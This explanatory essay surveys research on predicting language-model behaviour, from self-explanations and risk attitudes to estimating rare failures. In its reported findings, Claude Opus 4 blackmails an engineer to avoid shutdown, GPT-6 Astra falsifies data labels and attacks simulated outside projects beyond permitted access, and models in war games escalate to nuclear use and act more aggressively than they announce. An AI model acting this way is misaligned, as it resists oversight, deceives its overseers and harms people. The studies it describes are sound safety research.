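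In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". Explanations that people found more convincing were no better for predicting a model's answers (the correlation was about 0.02), so training models to give explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

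Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have done without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a comparison that does:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicts the model's new answer. It then predicts again with an explanation added. If the second predictions are right more often than the first, the explanations were useful.

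*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared predictions of model behavior made with and without explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model acting as predictor by about 30 percentage points, and of a stronger one by about 15. Some of this gain probably came from guessing more often. The predictors could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, below chance.

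The gain was far smaller for people. In a study with 28 participants, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes people much more confident but only slightly more accurate could do harm if it persuades someone to rely on a model in an important case.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, the cases where prediction is most needed. Five predictors, ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8, forecast how changes to the prompt would affect two Qwen models. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not help any of the five. After training to explain themselves better, the Qwen models gave explanations that helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were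 often wrong.

These results differ partly because the studies used different tasks. Hong and Roth used factual questions, where an explanation often contains a fact that also answers the changed version of the question. But an odd mistake may have a cause that the model can't report. Strong predictors also gain less from explanations, since they already forecast fairly well from the question and answer alone.

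Better training may still help people predict what a model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes rewarding a model's explanations according to how well they let an outsider predict its behavior. In its example, a model's explanation is that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a bad rule, but if the explanation were accurate, an auditor would know when the model refuses too much or too little.

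### The best predictor at each level

| What one predicts | Best predictor so far | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | An earlier run with the same context | Perfectly on a deterministic set-up, poorly for long sampled replies |
| Content | A sample of the model's replies to the same request | Well when most replies share an idea, such as time as a river |
| Kind of behaviour | An assessor for success or failure, or a measured rate when it is close to 0% or 100% | AUROC of 0.75 to 0.84 for assessors, near-certainty for extreme rates |
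| Rate over many prompts | A test on a random sample of such prompts | As precisely as the size of the sample allows |
| Average performance | Tests of an existing model, or scaling laws for a planned one | Well for loss, less well for test scores |

This ranking combines separate studies, which used different models and questions. None of them compared people, assessors and the model itself on the same task. People may do better than the surveys suggest when they know a subject well and have used one model for months.

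Most of the predictors in the table depend on a record of what the model did with similar inputs. A bank that has run a model on thousands of past loan applications can forecast the model's decisions on similar ones fairly well, even if it can't follow the computation. Its forecasts will be less reliable for a new kind of loan, just as the assessors did worse on new tests.

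## Whether unpredictability in small tasks carries over to important ones

Suppose a bank has used a language model for a year to answer emails and sort small loan applications, and is now considering letting it decide on large ones. Some people would object at once that nobody can even predict how the model will word an email. Their argument has three premises:

1. We cannot predict what a language model will produce in small tasks.
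2. If we cannot predict it in small tasks, we cannot predict it where much is at stake.
3. We should not delegate important decisions to something we cannot predict.

If all three are true, we should not delegate important decisions to language models.

Premise 1 is true of wording, since even the best guess at the exact text of a short paragraph will almost always be wrong. It is much less true of conduct. A forecaster can often say with near-certainty whether a model will refuse a request or get an easy question right. Premise 3 is about conduct, because a bank cares little about the adjectives in a rejection letter and a great deal about who gets a loan. If "predict" refers to wording in premise 1 and to conduct in premise 3, the conclusion doesn't follow. (Patients can't predict their surgeon's sentences either.)

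A defender can repair the argument by making every premise about conduct. Premise 1 is then that models sometimes fail at small tasks and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones. This is true, since even the best models occasionally fail questions on Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's November 2026 test of elementary questions. Premise 2 is that this remaining uncertainty is at least as great in important tasks, which researchers can test.

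### Why important decisions may be easier to predict

Many important decisions have few options. A condolence note can be worded in many acceptable ways, but a loan application usually ends in approval, rejection or a request for more information. Someone who knows only that a model approves 80% of applications can be right 80% of the time by always guessing "approved".

Important decisions also tend to have clear rules. If a bank never lends more than five times an applicant's income, anyone who knows the income and the loan amount requested can predict the result in many cases, as long as the model applies the rule reliably. Developers also put far more effort into how a model responds to a request about weapons than into its metaphors for time.

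Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found some support for the point about rules. They asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and recorded the certain amount at which a model stopped preferring the gamble. In some scenarios the gamble's worse outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. In others it was just less of something, such as revenue or trips.

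Rewording the prompt moved the switching point by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale in scenarios with a stated consequence, and by 0.15 to 0.24 in scenarios without one. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that answers are stable when a scenario leaves only one defensible rule, such as never risking the bridge. When the prompt doesn't establish whether to maximise a quantity or be careful, the model picks between them anew each time. There were only three scenarios of each kind, so this is suggestive at best.

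### Why they may be harder

Important situations can be rare in training data, which contains far more ordinary emails than accounts of bank collapses. Forecasts are also worse for unfamiliar tasks, as the assessors' results on new tests showed.

Important tasks are often long. A model that reviews a merger may read hundreds of pages and take dozens of steps, each of which affects the next. If each of 50 steps goes as expected 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole review goes as expected only 61% of the time.

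A deadline or an imminent loss is part of a model's context and may change what the model does. Its behavior in calm conditions may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior under pressure.

People also have more reason to manipulate a model when the stakes are high. Someone applying for a $10 million loan has good reason to try many versions of the application, while few people would put that effort into getting a slightly better email from a chatbot. Suppose a harmless rewording turns a rejection into an approval 3% of the time. If the attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 versions would have a 78% chance of at least one approval. In practice they wouldn't be independent, since borderline applications would flip often and hopeless ones hardly ever. Even so, instability that seems negligible across ordinary customers can greatly improve the odds for a customer who tries many wordings.

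None of these reasons answers the question for every task, because a decision with only two options can still be long, unfamiliar and a target of manipulation. The evidence varies by field.

### Raising only the stakes

The most direct test of premise 2 is to change only the stakes of a task. Mikaelson and colleagues did this with gambles whose average payouts ranged from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average, so the $10 million gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million. They had each model choose between each gamble and each of 41 guaranteed amounts, and repeated every choice 50 times.

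A model that only maximises the average payoff would give up the gamble, which is worth $10 million on average, for any certain amount above $10 million. A cautious model would accept less, and the table shows roughly how much less as a percentage of the gamble's average value.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
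| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | Within 4% of neutral | Within 4% of neutral |

Claude Opus 5, for example, would take about $9.50 instead of the $10 gamble, and about $8.5 million instead of the $10 million one.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had looked almost perfectly predictable in a smaller task, where the prize was 20 abstract tokens or nothing, with an average of 10. Their switching points varied by 0.03 tokens or less between repeated runs, and rewording the prompt hardly mattered. A tester could easily have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol always picks the higher average payoff, which would have been wrong for the $10 million gamble. This problem differs from the one in premise 2 because the small task was highly predictable but still misleading about the important one.

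The change was also fairly regular. All four leading models in the table became more cautious as the sums grew, so someone who had tested them at $10, $1,000 and $100,000 could have made a reasonable forecast for $10 million. Customers may also want greater caution with larger sums, and people in experiments with real money behave similarly. But the models' gambles involved no real money, and Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, whereas many of the most important decisions involve a small chance of disaster.

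They suggest that newer models are stable because they increasingly solve such problems by calculating the average payoff, which is the same however the question is phrased. If so, the models may lose that stability on questions that calculation can't answer. Claude Opus 5 relied on calculation less than the other leading models did, and was also less stable. Showing it all the choices at once instead of one at a time moved its switching point by 1.46 tokens, on a gamble worth an average of 10 tokens.

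In another experiment, the number of tokens won determined how much money a person received, how many extra computer chips an AI system received, or how strongly developers would steer that system towards helpful behaviour. Of 42 comparisons with and without such a consequence, 20 showed a reliable difference, and 18 of those were towards caution. A forecaster could have guessed this direction, but would have found it much harder to guess which consequences affected which model. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person, while Claude Opus 5 responded to every consequence for AI systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none at all.

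### Whether caution carries over between fields

A bank might hope that a model cautious in one field will be cautious in another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 100 people. Each model and person steered a drone through wind and obstacles, assessed emergency patients and managed an investment portfolio. They rated the danger of each situation from 0 to 100, and Sun and colleagues sorted their decisions into five levels of boldness.

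These two steps distinguish a model that fails to detect a danger from one that detects it and takes the risk anyway. For each model and task, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve of boldness against perceived danger and used the area under it to measure risk attitude.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. The main result of perfect agreement therefore depends on leaving out Grok 4. Even so, the agreement among the other five is unlikely to be luck. If the rankings were random, the chance that any five of the six models would rank in the same order in all three tasks would be at most about 1 in 2,400.

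Someone choosing a model can use a ranking to guess which of two models will be bolder in a new field, but not to predict whether either will approve a given loan. With Grok 4, even the ranking would have been badly wrong. How sharply a model's decisions responded to rising danger did not carry over between tasks the way boldness did.

The University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026) describes a closely related paper by the same group, due to appear at the NeurIPS conference in December 2026. Experts read records of the models' decisions without knowing which model had produced them, and ranked them by riskiness. Their impressions differed substantially from the measurements. If that holds more widely, a bank should measure a model's caution in its own field rather than infer it from the developer's reputation or the tone of the model's explanations.

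### Identical patients and identical lawsuits

Sun and colleagues also gave each model the same synthetic emergency patients 30 times, clearing its memory in between. Each time, the model rated the patient's risk before assigning one of five levels of urgency. Claude Sonnet 4.5's risk ratings did not vary. Grok 4's varied most, with a standard deviation of 12% of the average rating.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 each always assigned the same urgency to patients it had rated as about equally at risk. For such patients, GPT-5.2 chose its most common urgency level 91% of the time and Grok 4 only 66% of the time. In a real emergency room, a third of Grok 4's patients might therefore wait longer or shorter than others it had rated about equally at risk, for no apparent reason. But the patients were artificial, and nobody reworded their descriptions. The consistency figures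 also don't measure whether the urgency was medically right.

The results in law were much worse, though the models were older and the cases were deliberately difficult. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had a model condense each case to the facts and the best arguments for both sides, with the names changed. Then they asked three models which party should win, 20 times per case, with the temperature at zero.

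| Model | Cases in which the 20 answers were not all the same | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column is a strict measure because it counts a case as unstable if even one answer differs. If a model had a 5% chance of picking the other party each time, 64% of such cases would still count as unstable. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the answers in many of the unstable cases were nearly unanimous.

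A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. In a case about advertising and free speech, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers sometimes concluded that it did and sometimes that it didn't. A good lawyer could have predicted which issues an answer would discuss, but not which side would win.

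Each case had two possible outcomes and carefully organised arguments, so having few options is not enough to make a decision predictable. Predictability also depends on the rules, and in these cases the rules had left experienced judges divided. Nobody knows how often the same judges would have changed their votes if they had heard the case again with no memory of it. Most legal questions are easier, and the study doesn't show how stable the models would have been on those.

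The three models were also unstable on largely different cases. Only 24 of the 500 cases were unstable for all three, about twice as many as chance would produce. A lawyer would therefore have to run the model they are using several times to identify the risky cases, because difficulty alone isn't a reliable guide.

### Crises and deadlines

Some researchers have tested models in simulated military crises. In an early study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models to advise a US president during a confrontation with China over Taiwan. The models wrote their advice freely instead of choosing from a list, and the researchers compared 20 replies to the same prompt.

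They used a score that is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, and changing a text's meaning while keeping its form gave 0.37. They treated anything above 0.25 as a difference in meaning. All five models scored above that, the OpenAI models even at a temperature of 0.2. One pair of GPT-4 replies scored 0.73. The first reply recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, while the second recommended spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences.

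All five models gave more consistent advice in the second stage, when the crisis escalated and they had to respond to an incident in which a US ship misfired and killed Chinese personnel. Three of them were most consistent when China reacted with hostility instead of calling for calm. Shrivastava and colleagues think a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable options, which supports the first reason for doubting premise 2. Another possible explanation is that each model's context in the second stage also contained its own earlier advice, which was the same in every run and may have kept the later replies similar.

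In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. In each turn, each model forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne assigned each action a value, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the values.

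Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 with one. It crossed the threshold for tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude's median peak stayed near 850 in both conditions. A forecast based only on the games without a deadline would have been quite accurate for Claude's peaks but far too low for GPT-5.2's.

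The deadline may not have been the cause, because Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios instead of playing the same scenario with and without one. The deadline scenarios might have been more dangerous. Claude's steady peaks are slight evidence against this, though they were already so high that they had little room to rise. GPT-5.2 also played only a handful of games in each condition. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times a rule that simulated accidents had replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

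Predicting an opponent's moves was hard for the models, as it would be for a human forecaster. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average and GPT-5.2's by 97. Forecasts based on an opponent's past restraint could fail badly near a deadline. In the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

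Payne also compared Claude's announcements with its actions. They matched in 84% of its low-level moves, but 60% of its high-level moves were more aggressive than announced. Part of this difference arises because Payne grouped moves by how aggressive they turned out to be, and an extreme move is more likely to exceed the announcement before it, whatever the player's habits. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that honesty in small matters doesn't carry over to large ones.

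Some behavior was very easy to predict even at the highest stakes, though the pattern was not reassuring. The models had eight options that involved a concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in the entire tournament.

### The same mistake or a different one

A model may make the same mistake each time or fail in different ways on different attempts. Statisticians call the consistent part of the error bias and the inconsistent part variance. (Bias in this sense need not involve prejudice.) Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how models fail:

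error = bias² + variance

Bias and variance are easy to calculate for a question with a right and a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, its average distance from the right answer is 1 − p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to the error rate, 1 − p. In the earlier example, Model A was always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest, while Model B had a 90% chance of being right on each question.

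| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers per question. (For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a logarithmic version of the formula, but other versions gave similar results.)

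Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in attempts with longer-than-average reasoning than in shorter ones, even though both were about equally accurate.

This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where it has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that longer reasoning is partly a result of going wrong.

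In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of error due to variance fell with model size on easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. A larger model can behave more consistently overall even if this share rises. For example, if it cuts the error from 0.40 to 0.10 while the variance share rises from 50% to 80%, variance itself falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

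For premise 2, this means that a capable model will probably fail less often in an important task than an older one, but that its failures in long, difficult tasks will be hard to anticipate from earlier failures. Hägele and colleagues expect such failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks all had a clear right answer, and they believe the models had been trained towards roughly the right target. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong target, bias could come to dominate as the model improves.

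Whether variance or bias is worse depends on who bears the errors. A bank with 10,000 small loans can tolerate variance because random mistakes largely cancel out, but bias is more dangerous for it. If the model always overestimates the income of construction workers, many of the bank's loans to them may fail in the same recession, and applicants who discover the flaw can exploit it.

With bias, a rejected applicant gains nothing by applying again, and every bank that uses the same model may reject them too. But people can discover a consistent pattern and challenge it. With variance, the applicant has another chance, but identical people are treated differently, which can be unacceptable in itself. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was permanently removed from office by the state's supreme court.

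Variance does the most harm when someone makes a decision only once and cannot reverse it. If a government follows bad advice in a nuclear crisis, it doesn't help that the advice would have been good on average. But a highly capable system that consistently pursued a harmful goal would be worse for everyone than an erratic one, because the effects of its actions would accumulate.

Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question, and variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. If a bank asked Model B nine times and took the majority answer, accuracy would rise from 90% to 99.9%, while Model A's would stay at 90%. This works for advice that someone can collect before acting, but much less well for a model that acts step by step, because it can't repeat an action such as a payment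 and keep only the best result.

Stable answers can also be heavily biased. In the legal study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times in nearly 90% of cases but agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance. More than three quarters of its disagreements must have come from cases in which it picked the losing party all 20 times.

### Good conduct in ordinary conversation

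People can also make the opposite mistake to premise 2 and infer that a model will behave well when the stakes are high because it behaves well in everyday conversation. Developers rely on a version of this inference when they hope that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as they intend, will carry over to situations they didn't train on.

Ordinary conversations with a model have not always shown how it would act when more was at stake. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe earlier Anthropic tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's shorter post on the research, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic had released that model for general use, and few of its users would have guessed from ordinary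 conversations that it could behave this way.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that test. Whether this is reassuring depends on how Anthropic achieved it, because a model can learn to pass one test without behaving differently in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on cases like the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

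Training carried over better when it explained the reasons for good conduct. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an article about the research, reports that in one experiment, training on examples of good behaviour cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the same examples cut it to 3%. Training on examples in which the model advised users about their ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that imitated the test. The effect therefore carried over from giving advice to acting.

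*Teaching Claude why* also reports that Anthropic trained models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut misbehaviour in the dilemmas by more than a factor of three, although the material was unrelated to the test scenario. But the post warns that developers can't assume the effects of standard training on human feedback will keep carrying over as they train models for new kinds of work.

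Some kinds of alignment training therefore carry over much further than others. But these figures all come from fictional dilemmas, so they don't show that carry-over is reliable in general.

Alignment training can also have unintended effects on decisions. Ouyang and Yun studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more averse to financial risk. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk, and the caution persisted under prompts meant to counteract it. A bank that switched to a better-behaved model might therefore turn down more loans that are risky but sound, even if the model's replies to customers hardly changed.

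## Estimating the chance of rare, serious behaviour from tests

Even if a bank tests a model on 1,000 loan applications and finds no serious errors, the model could make thousands of them in the next million applications.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the model makes a serious error on each application with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when

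(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3 / n

If a behaviour never appears in a set of tests, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on its rate by dividing three by the number of tests. This is called the rule of three. For 1,000 clean tests, it gives an upper limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were any higher, all 1,000 tests would be clean less than one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests can't show that.

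| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a failure that a small test could miss. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 1,000 runs would have had an 18% chance of seeing no falsification. When Apollo used prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts the rate for those prompts below about 0.015%.

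The rule holds only if the tests are independent, somebody notices every failure, and the tests resemble real use. Even then, ruling out very rare failures requires a huge number of tests. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while popular models answer billions a day.

### Elicitation probability

An ordinary test records only whether one reply was acceptable, so it can miss a dangerous answer that the model gives occasionally. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that sampling the model once on that prompt produces a given behaviour. Two prompts may both pass an ordinary test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and should worry the developer much more than the other, at 1 in 10 million.

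If people send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and get one reply to each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Often a few prompts account for most of this risk. Suppose 9,999 out of 10,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the last has a one-in-two chance. If each prompt is run once, the 9,999 ordinary prompts have about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour at least once, and including the last prompt raises that to just over 50%. A tester who picks 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts at random has a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one, and would then underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50.

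The risk can also be high without any especially dangerous prompt. If a million prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the expected number of failures is ten, and at least one is practically certain. Jones and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where the chance of some harmful output became high even though no single prompt regularly produced one.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

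To forecast a large deployment, a developer needs to know how dangerous the worst prompts will be, including prompts that are too rare to appear in the tests. Jones and colleagues estimate this by extending a line from small tests to larger numbers, much as scaling laws do for loss. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. A probability of 0.0001 has a score of about −2.2, 0.01 has about −1.5, and 0.5 has about 0.4.

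Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods, implies that the top end of many distributions has one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the shape called Gumbel, for which the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts. In the made-up example below, the first two rows come from a test with 1,000 prompts, and the last two are forecasts.

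| How rare the prompt is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

In this example, hardly any test prompt produced the behaviour more than 1% of the time. Someone who sampled one reply to each would probably have seen it rarely or never. Yet the line suggests that the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce it about one time in five.

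### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 computer-written prompts for each. They used a separate set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants. The behaviour was usually writing one specific harmful sentence, because the probability of a given sentence can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

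The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some of the other forecasts must have been far off, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The absolute errors averaged under 2 percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues also calculated the extremes by fitting a bell curve to all the scores. This simpler method was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores, probably because thousands of harmless prompts determine the shape of the bell curve, while the risk depends on a handful of extreme ones.

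Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, because a developer may rely on one when deciding to release a model. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so a method that does so 34% of the time tends to overestimate. That is probably the better way to err, though a developer who gets many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

The method also did better than the bell curve at forecasting the chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts to forecast this chance for up to 500,000 uses. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 320 for the bell curve.

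A model could give the same harmful information in many different words, so checking for one specific sentence can miss it. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

They also applied it to models that nobody was trying to misuse. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as for a sales or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller when no instructions in the test set had yet made the bad choice the more likely one, which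 is when a forecast is most useful. The errors in those cases were 14 and 18 points.

Each forecast depends on ten data points, and a different random set of test prompts could move the line considerably. The deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but checking that directly was too expensive.

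### Making rare failures common

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling is slow. With 500 samples, there is a 95% chance of seeing no failure at all. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies much more often. They then correct for the change:

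estimated probability = average of [1 if the reply is harmful, otherwise 0] × p(reply) / q(reply)

Here p is the probability that the original model would write the reply, and q is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues used this technique, called importance sampling, to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, a small sample will probably miss those failures.

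Angell and colleagues' method estimates the risk for one prompt at a time. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search across prompts in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate similar prompts, and again keep the worst. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after three stages represent the worst 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 replies, Eshra and colleagues could estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write extremely long replies, which waste computing power.

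The resulting rate is for one artificial set of prompts, which a formula assembles from random numbers. When Eshra and colleagues assembled the prompts from another model's vocabulary, the rates changed substantially. They warn against treating these rates as estimates of how often the problem occurs in real use, and recommend using them to compare models under the same conditions.

### Knowing the rate but not the form

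Suppose a bank learns that one in 10,000 of the letters its model writes contains a serious error. The error might be a wrong date or another customer's account details. The bank would need different safeguards for each, and the error rate doesn't help it choose between them.

Collecting examples is the obvious way to find out, but at that rate each one takes about 10,000 letters. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether realistic examples of a rare behaviour can be produced with less computation. They took 20 prompts from real conversations and generated 50 million replies to each with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. They then searched the billion replies for seven easily recognised features, such as a swear word, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. They used the results to build 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's rate ranges from about 1 in 100,000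 to 1 in 10.

For each task, a method has to produce examples that cover the different forms the behaviour takes in genuine ones and leave out forms the model would hardly ever produce by itself. At least one in ten of the method's replies must also show the behaviour.

No method produced realistic examples with little computation. Giving the model special instructions took little computation, but the examples stopped getting more realistic after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training the model further on genuine examples kept improving the results and caught up after about a million runs, but someone must first find those examples, which is the work that the methods are meant to avoid. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier research was more efficient.

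One of the prompts asked what "get sandbagged" means, and about one reply in 18,000 contained a swear word. In the genuine example from Xun and colleagues, the model swears while trying to explain the phrase. One set of special instructions instead produced an insult aimed at the user, and a method that alters the model's internal activity produced gibberish. A developer who saw only the insult might spend months trying to fix hostility towards users, when the real problem was crude language in an otherwise ordinary answer.

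The low-compute methods also failed to produce realistic examples from two models with about 30 billion parameters. On two more serious behaviours, which another language model had to judge, every method did worse than on the main tasks. These experiments were short and involved single replies. Predicting what form a rare failure would take over hours of work with a bank's files is probably harder.

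Testers who search for failures may find a clear example of what can go wrong without learning whether it would happen once a day or once a century.

### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three and Jones and colleagues' forecasts both assume that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts in real use. Researchers call a difference between the two mixes "distribution shift". For a bank, it could come from a new type of loan, a change in the law, or applicants who have learned which phrases improve their chances with the model.

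A small shift in the mix of applications can matter more than a large number of tests. Suppose 1% of next year's applications are of a type that the bank didn't test, and the model makes a serious error on 5% of those. That adds 500 serious errors per million applications. Another million tests of the old types would not reveal any of them.

One sentence in the context can have a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it appeared to have internet access. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when it had no instructions about whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out access more explicitly. A developer who tested only with the explicit rule would have underestimated the rate without it by a factor of 30.

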